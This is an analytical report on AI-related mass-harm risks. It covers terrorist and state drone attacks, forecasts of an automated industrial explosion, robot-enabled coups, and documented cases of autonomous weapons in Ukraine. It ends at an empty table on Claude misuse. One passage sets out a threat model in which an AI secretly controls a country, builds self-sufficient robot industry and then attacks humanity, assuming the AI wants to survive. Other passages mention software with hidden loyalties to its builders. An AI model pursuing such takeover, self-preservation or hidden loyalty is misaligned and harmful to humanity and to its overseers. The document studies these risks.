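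Counts of attacks are easier to find than counts of deaths. The largest death tolls come from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since 2023. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* classes the RSF as a non-state armed group. The UN Human Rights Office documented the killing of over 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, and drones killed close to three-quarters of them, according to allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026). Bernacchi (2026), in *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*, puts the number killed by drones at more than 1,630.

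That total covers both sides, so it is not a count of deaths caused by a non-state group. In June, local monitors blamed the RSF for drone strikes that killed at least 23 civilians in El-Obeid, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rights Groups Blame RSF Paramilitary for Drone Strikes That Hit Civilians* (2026). The army, a state force, carried out a much deadlier strike in October and said it was aiming at paramilitary forces, according to Ynet's *At least 226 reported killed in Sudan drone strike on crowded market* (2026). The North Africa Post's *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,000 Civilians in Sudan* (2026) cites an ACLED count of at least 2,670 people, including fighters, killed in drone attacks by all sides in 2025.

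The drone strikes in Sudan partly support the sceptics. None of them came near a thousand deaths, and the UN's account does not mention swarms or autonomous targeting. But the toll over a year reached the thousands. Between October 20 and November 4, 2026, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the RSF also hit electricity and fuel sites in 11 states, causing blackouts and shortages that affected millions of people. Conventional weapons can therefore do mass harm, but the attackers in Sudan were large armed forces with foreign suppliers and a steady stream of new drones, advantages that a terrorist cell lacks.

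Attackers may also need fewer drones to do great harm if they target infrastructure. Kallenborn and colleagues cite the 2019 drone attack on oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, which made Saudi Arabia suspend more than half of its daily oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran, so a state was probably behind this attack too.

### How much the record can reassure

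The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a short record is weak evidence about a technology that is changing so quickly. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in how violent groups adopt a technology: flawed experiments, refinement of methods, a sharp rise in effective use after a breakthrough, and a response by security forces. An observer in the early phases would see mostly failures and might conclude that the technology did not suit terrorists. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 analysis published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, forecast a new burst of terrorist drone activity because the war in Ukraine had sped up innovation. The increases in Colombia and Africa that year fit the forecast.

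The record is still useful evidence that secretive groups have trouble organising, keeping skilled members and trusting new weapons, and cheaper drones do little to change that. It shows far less about what those groups would do if coordinating software became as easy to use as a phone app. Autonomy could also help governments more than their opponents. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* treats the matter as open, and its questions include whether each extra machine adds less than the one before and whether insurgents could make or smuggle components in bulk.

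Scharre predicted that attacks would become more frequent and larger. So far they have become more frequent, but their size has grown slowly. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if a small group with no territory or state sponsor carried out a coordinated attack with a hundred drones, even if nobody died.

### Compared with biological, nuclear and cyber risks

It is easier to get started with drones than with biological or nuclear weapons, but harder to kill very large numbers of people with them. A one-way drone can be used only once, so killing more people generally requires more drones, while a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people the attacker infects.

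CSIS notes that biological weapons are difficult to make because they require laboratories, materials and practical experience, and it warns against assuming that AI removes all of these barriers. Most terrorist groups have shown little interest in mass killing with disease, which could also reach their own supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. Yet even Aum Shinrikyo, which had many scientists and engineers, achieved only limited weaponisation. The CSIS brief still recommends sustained attention to chemical and biological risks, because even a small chance of catastrophe justifies vigilance. It makes no such recommendation about drone swarms, and predicts that the main near-term effects of AI on terrorism will come from activities such as recruitment, fraud and disinformation.

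The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the sceptics even more strongly, and Maas and colleagues also ranked nuclear weapons combined with AI well above autonomous weapons. Governments already have thousands of warheads, so a false warning or a hasty decision could start a catastrophe without anyone having to solve a production problem first.

Cyberattacks are even cheaper to scale up than drone attacks, because copying software costs almost nothing. But they kill indirectly, for example by disabling a hospital or a power grid. As of mid-2026, researchers had not confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although criminals and states carry out cyberattacks constantly.

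These assessments use different thresholds and do not share a set of probabilities, so any ranking of the threats is a judgement. In the worst case, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic would probably kill far more people than drones. Drones are the most likely of the three to be used in a deadly attack in the next year, because armed groups already use them every week. The maximum death toll from drones is also the least fixed, because it depends on how many an attacker can build and how quickly they can replace losses.

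## The view that automated industry is the larger danger

Some researchers worry less about drones than about the industry behind them, because the possible death toll from drones depends so much on production. They expect the decisive change to come when mines, power stations and factories can run and multiply without people's cooperation, making drones among other products.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. He expects such an economy to need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country could field more firepower than a populous one. Governments have had to give some weight to their citizens' interests because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore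 their people, and Binder fears that full automation could put every state in that position. He does not think this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how such an economy might arise. They expect AI to take over thinking work before manual work, because text and software supply much more training data than the physical world does.

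In the first stage, AI directs human labour. It watches workers through the cameras and microphones on their phones and advises them as they work. It also redesigns factory processes and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

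Fully autonomous robot factories come next. These factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so together they can reproduce the whole set without any single robot having to copy itself. Output then no longer depends on the number of workers, which companies cannot manufacture, and each increase in output makes further increases possible.

In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals. Nobody has such machines, so Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast they could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the estimated limit is a doubling time of days or weeks.

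The political danger arrives well before nanotechnology, once robots have replaced the workers who could have walked out.

### How long would a doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of a robot workforce in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to run them. One way is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers held about $2.10 of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they added that year. If they reinvested all that value, their buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Labour costs make this too optimistic, but robots can work through the night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate is a year or less.

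The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would earn back that cost in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, and the expense of building them quickly lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on engineers and managers shorten it to about one year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation and adds that outside investors would rush in, so the number of robots could grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow.

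The two methods agree only after several rough adjustments. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a "rough research note", and in one place they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) has a firmer basis. It uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one holds. From these, Binder calculates how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. With 2017 production methods, robots in place of workers and plants running around the clock, output doubles in about 1.2 years, even after allowing for the cost of the robots, more expensive minerals and fuel, and construction delays. The doubling time rises to about 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because there would be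 no one to staff extra factories.

Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what it has to copy, and steel, machinery, buildings and power stations take longer.

If a stock of N₀ machines doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

An industry that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years. If two countries grow at the same rate and one begins two years earlier, it stays ahead by a factor of 2^(2/T), where T is the doubling time in years.

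| Doubling time (T) | Origin of the figure | Growth in ten years | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots, from Davidson and Hadshar | 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.2 years | Binder's series, with some output consumed | 23 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | Rough central estimate of both | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | Middle of Binder's range for redesigned production | About 1 million times | 16 times |

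The case for overwhelming power therefore depends on the doubling time, T. A two-year lead might decide a war if T is six months, but it hardly matters if T is six years. Growth is also sensitive to the assumptions. The tables in the series show that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, if plants run as they do now. This would reduce growth over ten years from about 320 times to about 27 times, although Binder's essay says the higher cost would make no significant difference to growth.

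The doubling time would change too, because production usually gets cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar use records from other industries to estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. Suppose the doubling time, T, starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The tenth doubling then comes after about 5.4 years instead of ten. If the pattern continued, the stock would become infinite after six years, so the pattern must stop before then. Davidson and Hadshar run into the same problem when they extend these trends until the earth can hold no more robots. Their cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days, and their most aggressive one gives less than a second. The method can't support any figure that far beyond the evidence.

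Growth would start slowly because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at full speed. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, in which energy output takes four to five years to double for the first time and about half as long for the second. The third part considers an industry that no longer designs its methods around human workers. Factories would need no offices or canteens and could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and doubling times would fall to between four and eight months.

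Output of established kinds of robot is growing more slowly than Binder's economy would at full speed. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that annual output has been doubling about every 33 months for drones and about every eight years for robotic arms. Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but companies made only about 16,000 of them in 2025. A surge in demand like those of wartime might cut the doubling time for drones and robotic arms to between 10 and 16 months. If such a surge began at the end of 2027, they think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, with ordinary human managers and workers. The world could therefore have enormous numbers of drones without an industrial explosion, but automation would still matter because it would remove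 the need for the people who now make them.

### Ore, energy and permits

Factories cannot multiply faster than their supply of metal grows. Copper is the best test of this limit, because it is widely used and its ores are getting poorer. The ore that miners dig contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, it would contain about 0.15 percent, and mines would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

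Binder replies that aluminium, which is far more plentiful, can replace copper in most electrical uses, and that mining is such a small part of the economy that even large cost increases barely slow growth. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth before. But that record comes from economies that took decades to double, which gave miners and engineers time to adapt. Binder's case is stronger because he works through the metals one by one, but his estimates stop at a tenfold economy, which is just over three doublings, and the thousandfold figure requires about ten.

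Some states may also be unable to get finished parts, even if ore is plentiful. According to RUSI, a British defence research institute, China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and magnet shortages have already halted production of Tesla's humanoid robot. A country that wanted an independent robot industry would have to build its own supply or avoid such parts.

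Energy is the tighter limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. At the costs forecast for 2030, running everything on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, would lengthen the doubling time in the series from a little under a year to about a year and a half, which would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

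Governments could also refuse permission to build. Binder's doubling time of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay, a strong assumption about planning offices and courts. He accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts that it could stop it, because the profits would be huge and a ban in one country would give others an advantage. For example, suppose two equal countries could each double their output every ten months by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

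This reply shows why a worldwide halt would be hard to maintain, but it does not show that many countries would choose to grow at full speed. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder made a similar objection, that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Speed would probably differ a lot between countries. Denain and Rivière find that Chinese companies can build a factory in six to nine months, while most Western countries need two years or more. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build the most capable AI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

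### Robot forces and coups

Automation could also shift power within a country, possibly long before anyone had built a self-multiplying industry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and officials and workers can resist afterwards by refusing orders or going on strike. If robots replaced the soldiers and AI systems replaced the officials and workers, one person might seize and hold a state without anyone else's consent.

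A coup does not need a large force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not step in. A leader with a modest number of obedient robots might therefore seize power while most of the army was still human, though human units could also stop the coup.

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways someone might come to command such a force. A government might buy robots that obey one leader even when the order is illegal. The builders of the software might give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. Someone with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else might take over machines already in service. Or a small group might secretly build its own force.

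Only a secret military build-up depends on automated industry. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the authorities notice. An automated factory has no workers who might report what it makes. A company with a near-monopoly on AI could also first dominate ordinary industry, then switch its plants to making weapons when someone challenged it. It might not need force, because if it kept growing faster than the rest of the country, it could legally buy most of the country's resources.

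All of this requires AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and machines that can do most of a soldier's work. Armies also have good reasons to distrust a force that a single person could turn against them. Davidson and colleagues fear that a war or a crisis would override this caution. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and require systems to refuse unlawful orders. A robot that reliably refused such orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, but its designer would have to decide in advance what it should do when a president and a court disagreed about the law.

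### Why an AI would need robots

An AI that got rid of humanity would lose the people who keep its computers running by mending power lines, replacing worn-out parts and making new chips. An AI in a data centre could not run without the power grid, whereas humanity could survive its loss, though with terrible suffering.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, with the industry that supports them, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy itself too. The argument assumes that the AI wants to survive, and one that did not care about surviving could act much sooner.

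One proposed route to self-sufficiency requires neither nanotechnology nor an AI vastly cleverer than people. The AI takes control of a single country, perhaps through a leader who relies on its advice or through a staged coup, and keeps its role secret. Controlling the state gives it territory, an army and a reason to keep outsiders away. Robots then build more robots until they can run the power supply and make computer chips, which is probably the hardest part. The AI waits until then to attack the rest of the world, mainly with biological and nuclear weapons and to a lesser extent with drones.

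The proposal allows about a year for the building stage, which looks far too short. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. In Binder's model, the whole American economy takes about four years to build 20 million robots, even though it can already automate any job. A smaller country working in secret would presumably take longer.

Forecasts of when AI could become self-sufficient differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years. They disagree mostly about robot bodies. Cotra believes today's humanoid robots are of little use because their software is poor, while Lee believes their hands are too crude and they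 break down too often. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not replace a human worker, whose body repairs itself.

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

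Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. Binder thinks such gaps hardly matter, because an economy in which people did one task in 20 could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Both can be right, because an economy needs less automation to grow than to run without people. It could become 20 times larger and still stop if the people doing the remaining tasks went on strike.

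### Building in view of rivals

Ordinary mines, power stations and factories are hard to hide, so other countries would have time to respond. They could speed up their own programmes, cut off supplies or even attack. An AI that had secretly taken over a country would be most exposed at this stage, before its robots could maintain themselves.

A dangerous build-up of robot factories might not need to be hidden. Companies and governments want these factories and will pay for them, so the build-up could look like an economic boom. Outsiders could count the factories without knowing whose orders the machines would follow in a crisis. Being able to see the factories therefore protects people much better against an openly hostile state than against a trusted supplier.

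Nuclear weapons also give rivals some protection. If production doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader four times the production. That would be a great advantage in a long conventional war, but it would not by itself stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating. To do that, the leader would need a longer head start, faster growth or new weapons that changed the nuclear balance.

### Seizing machines or directing people

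An attacker might save years by seizing existing machines. Binder modelled a related case in which houses, shops and other property could be stripped for use in new industry. Even with unrealistically good recovery, this brought the first doubling of energy output forward by only a few months. The gain was small partly because much of the existing stock is housing, which is useless for building factories, and partly because the model protected people's living standards. An AI or a dictator who did not care about living standards could take more, but would still have the wrong kind of equipment.

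Seizing existing machines works much better for someone who only wants control. A person or an AI that took over a working power station would want it to keep producing power, so it would not need to be rebuilt. This makes existing robots more important for a coup than for an industrial explosion, and the danger grows with every robot that armies and companies put into service. Seizing machines would not immediately end an AI's dependence on people, because the machines wear out. An AI that killed everyone and tried to rely on salvaged machines would need to start making chips before its last robots failed.

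The AI could also keep human workers and direct them, and paid workers might not know who they were working for. Cotra imagines workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing unskilled jobs as an AI instructs them. She accepts that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work. An AI may therefore be able to rule humanity without robots that can replace all human labour, though it would need them to outlive humanity.

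As long as the AI needed many workers, those workers could bring it down by refusing to work. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine the number falling to thousands, at which point a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough. Lee thinks thousands could never be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world and someone would have to be present at each mine and each broken cable.

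## How far weapons already choose their own targets

An automated factory could build drones by the million, but if each one needs a pilot, the number of pilots still limits an attack. News reports call many drones "autonomous" without saying which of the pilot's tasks the software has taken over. Those tasks are finding possible targets, choosing which to attack and, in a group, sometimes coordinating with other drones, for instance by dividing up the search. Software has probably done each of these in combat, but nobody has yet shown a large group of drones doing all three together.

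### From radar hunters to the Gaza swarm

Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters without an operator's help, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) points out. Its task is far easier than that of a drone that must pick out a soldier or a truck on camera, because a radar gives off a distinctive signal.

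The first widely reported claim about that harder task came from a UN panel of experts, which wrote in 2021 that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they had chosen their own targets on that occasion, or that they had killed anyone. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack. The case shows little more than that such a weapon may have been on the battlefield by 2020.

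In Gaza in May 2021, Israel used drones that coordinated with each other but apparently did not choose their own targets. Kallenborn, in Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, called it the first use of a true drone swarm in combat. A small number of drones searched together and sent what they found to an app, which combined it with other intelligence. Mortars and ground-launched missiles then helped to strike dozens of targets. Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm had decided whom to kill, although some media reports suggested it had.

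Ukraine has since made coordination more common. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, its army uses small groups of armed drones, with software from the company Swarmer deciding which drone attacks first and when. This reduces the pilots' work, but deciding the order of an attack is much easier than deciding what should be attacked.

### The test near Bakhmut

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test from two years earlier (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that at least two people died and that they were probably the first killed by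 autonomous drones.

The account comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. He owns a Ukrainian drone company, so he was in a position to know, but he also has drones to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons able to select and engage targets without a person, though Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

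Outsiders will struggle to check what happened. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video and had no link to an operator. The death count must therefore come from some other observation, and there may be no record of what the drones' cameras saw before they struck.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the software both found the targets and made the final decision to attack. People chose the area, the time and the rule for choosing targets, which was to attack everything. This is the closest known case to the indiscriminate weapon that Choussat believes needs no new technology, though it took place on a front line, where the users could expect to find mostly enemy soldiers. It is not evidence that the drones could tell a soldier from a farmer. It is also weak evidence of a swarm, because Mako calls the ten drones that but describes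 no coordination between them. They may just have been massed drones.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, perhaps because it went badly or because the company or the army had legal or political doubts. Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better because investigators had wreckage to examine. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone hit a building near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence.

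Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had studied the remains of this drone and others that struck the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six had flown together, and none was transmitting. They contained small commercial computers. Russia had not encrypted the one in this drone, so the investigators could see which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

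They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software, which had apparently learned to look for propane tanks, was to pick the final target. The drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had killed civilians.

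The people who examined the wreckage were all on Ukraine's side of the war, so the Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) presents the finding as Ukraine's view. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made those computers. This supports the claim about the hardware but doesn't show what the software did on July 6. The newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

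Headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) are slightly exaggerated. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim", which also makes legal responsibility harder to assign. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon in this report's sense because software was to make the final choice after launch, though it had very little to choose from. The three people died because the drone crashed, and a drone following a fixed course with no AI on board could have killed them in the same way.

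The radio silence is evidence that no operator was steering the six drones, but it also suggests that they were not coordinating with each other, at least by radio. They appear to have been massed drones, as the ten near Bakhmut may have been.

Kallenborn's argument from scale did not include figures for how many drones reach their targets or how many people each one kills. These two cases offer little basis for estimating either, since one attack was on soldiers at the front and the other was aimed at fuel tanks. Still, in both cases the attackers seem to have killed fewer people than the number of drones they launched.

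### What people still did in the demonstrations

Companies and armies have shown more coordination in tests than anyone has documented in these two attacks, but they have usually left the choice of target to a person. On a farm in Maryland, the US-based company Auterion sent five small drones against a working Cold War tank. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described the test in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) carries her article in Ukrainian. The operator looked at the tank through the lead drone's camera, picked a separate point on it for each drone and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. A person therefore found and chose the target, while the software guided the final approach and coordinated the drones.

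Auterion's strikes in Ukraine also involve more human control than the word "autonomous" suggests. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes there, including hundreds in which AI helped identify the target. A spokesperson for the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment on the figures. Each drone acts alone, and Meier says a human commander always checks a target that the AI has found and chosen before allowing the strike. Manson writes that the technology could already carry out the whole process without a person.

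A Swedish test in January 2026 left more decisions to the software. A single BAE Systems drone, running software from the company Scaleout, flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and its limits, including a map described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), and someone pressed a button to begin. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. The test shows that one machine can both find and choose a target among a few objects on a range with no reported civilian traffic. BAE Systems' announcement of the event did not mention the strike.

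The United States is testing groups of drones through Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 selected participants. In its first live-fire test, at Camp Blanding in Florida in January 2026, three Auterion drones destroyed three inflatable tanks. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that this was the first armed drone swarm attack on US soil. One operator gave the drones their objectives and authorised the strikes, and the drones then found their own way to the targets (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*).

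Larger groups of drones have flown, but they did less. Auterion has controlled two swarms of 11 drones each, and told the journalist John Biggs that it had shown 22 drones with the US Marine Corps, which may be the same demonstration. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes ten quadcopters from the defence company Saab that relayed video to soldiers on the ground in Sweden. In 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones gathered into formations and regrouped over a test range.

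| Event | Drones | Who or what found the target | Who or what chose it | Did the drones coordinate? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix test, 2016 | 103 | No target | No target | Yes | Released the drones and set the task |
| Gaza, 2021 | A small number | Drones, with other intelligence | People, as far as anyone has shown | Yes, in the search | Decided what to strike, using other weapons as well |
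| Near Bakhmut, 2024 (unconfirmed) | 10 | Software | Software | Not known | Picked the area and launched the drones |
| Sweden, January 2026 | 1 | Software | Software | Only one drone | Drew the area, set limits, kept a pilot ready |
| Florida, January 2026 | 3 | A person | A person | Yes | Set objectives and authorised the strikes |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 | People found the site, software was to find the object | Software, within that site | Apparently not | Chose the site and the kind of object |
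| Maryland, reported August 2026 | 5 | A person, through a drone's camera | A person | Yes | Picked five points and pressed a button |

Group size alone is therefore a poor measure of how far the drones in the table choose their own targets. More than a hundred drones could fly in formation a decade ago, but the only drone in the table shown to have ranked several objects and attacked one of them was flying alone.

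### How errors grow with numbers

In June 2026, Swarm Forge tested whether drones could tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, but human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the software had probably fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert.

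*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that software trained on examples becomes less accurate when conditions differ from those examples, as when an army changes its uniforms or the fighting moves to a different landscape. Most of the paper's cases are hypothetical, such as a surveillance drone that mistakes aid convoys for enemy movements, but the pickups are a real example of the same kind of failure.

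Even accurate software can be dangerous in a city, because nearly everything there is civilian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 10,000 vehicles, that 100 of them are military, and that the software labels 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will pick out 99 of the military vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so half of its targets will be civilian. The same software would look far safer in a test on a range where half the vehicles were military.

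Mass harm becomes more likely when many drones make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 drones each inspect one civilian vehicle, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking. If their errors are independent, there will be ten wrongful attacks on average and almost always fewer than 20. But drones that run identical software in the same light and weather may all go wrong together. In the extreme case, all 1,000 would wrongly attack one time in 100, and none would the other 99 times. The average is still ten, so a commander who knows only the error rate for single drones cannot tell which kind of risk a large force carries. Coordination can make this worse because, as Kallenborn warned, one drone can pass its mistake to the rest.

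Groups of drones may also do things that nobody planned. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites AI research in which learning systems exploited opportunities their designers had not foreseen, and Colijn and Podar doubt that testers can look for behaviour they have not imagined. Laboratory work on AI supports this worry, but there is no clear example of a drone swarm doing this in combat. Two opposing forces could surprise their owners even if each behaved as designed. Mako fears a military "flash crash", in which automated attacks and defences trigger one another faster than commanders can intervene. Most of the deaths would then come from the wider war, so a small error could lead to mass harm even if drones never carried out a large massacre.

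An attacker of the kind Choussat describes need not worry about misidentification, but would still lose drones to crashes and duds. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia included several drones that had failed to explode. Better engineering would reduce accidental killings, but it would also make a planned massacre easier.

### What would show dependable autonomy at scale

The most useful figure would be how often human commanders overrule the software. If Manson is right that the technology can already do the whole job, only policy requires the commander's approval, and an army could drop it quickly. A very low rejection rate over thousands of strikes, in several kinds of terrain, would suggest that the software no longer needed the check. A total of 6,000 strikes can't be used to judge this without the number of targets rejected.

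Tests would also have to be large. A run of about 3,000 correct decisions gives roughly 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, but only if each decision is an independent trial. A thousand drones looking at the same street on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because they can all make the same mistake. To test for shared errors, an army would have to fly the whole group many times, in unfamiliar places with civilian traffic and against opponents trying to deceive it. It would also have to let outside observers record what each drone chose.

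No public test has come close to a swarm of thousands of drones. The official in charge of Swarm Forge said after the June round that the Pentagon had not found one company able to do everything it needed, and was counting on a "team of teams". Radio links and onboard computing power were still causing problems. The Pentagon planned to try releasing several drones from a single launcher in September.

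Evidence of a danger to civilians could come much sooner, because an indiscriminate attack does not need software that passes these tests. It would be sufficient evidence if an armed force repeated the reported Bakhmut test with hundreds of drones, and most of them reached the chosen area and attacked whatever they found there.

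## Whether general-purpose AI gives small groups the missing expertise

The software that lets a drone find or choose a target has so far come mostly from armies, defence companies and their suppliers. The sceptics see the skill needed to write it as one of the main obstacles for a terrorist cell. General-purpose AI models now write a great deal of software, so they might remove that obstacle.

AI might let people with no engineering training build something they otherwise could not, or it might let trained engineers finish sooner and with fewer colleagues. Fears about terrorist cells are mostly about novices, but nearly all the evidence from real weapons projects concerns people who already had the relevant skills.

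### Six projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude, its AI model, for work on conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic had not reported this kind of misuse before. Governments and UN panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but a company whose product does some of the engineering can notice a project while it is still being designed.

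| Place | Who was behind it, in Anthropic's assessment | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
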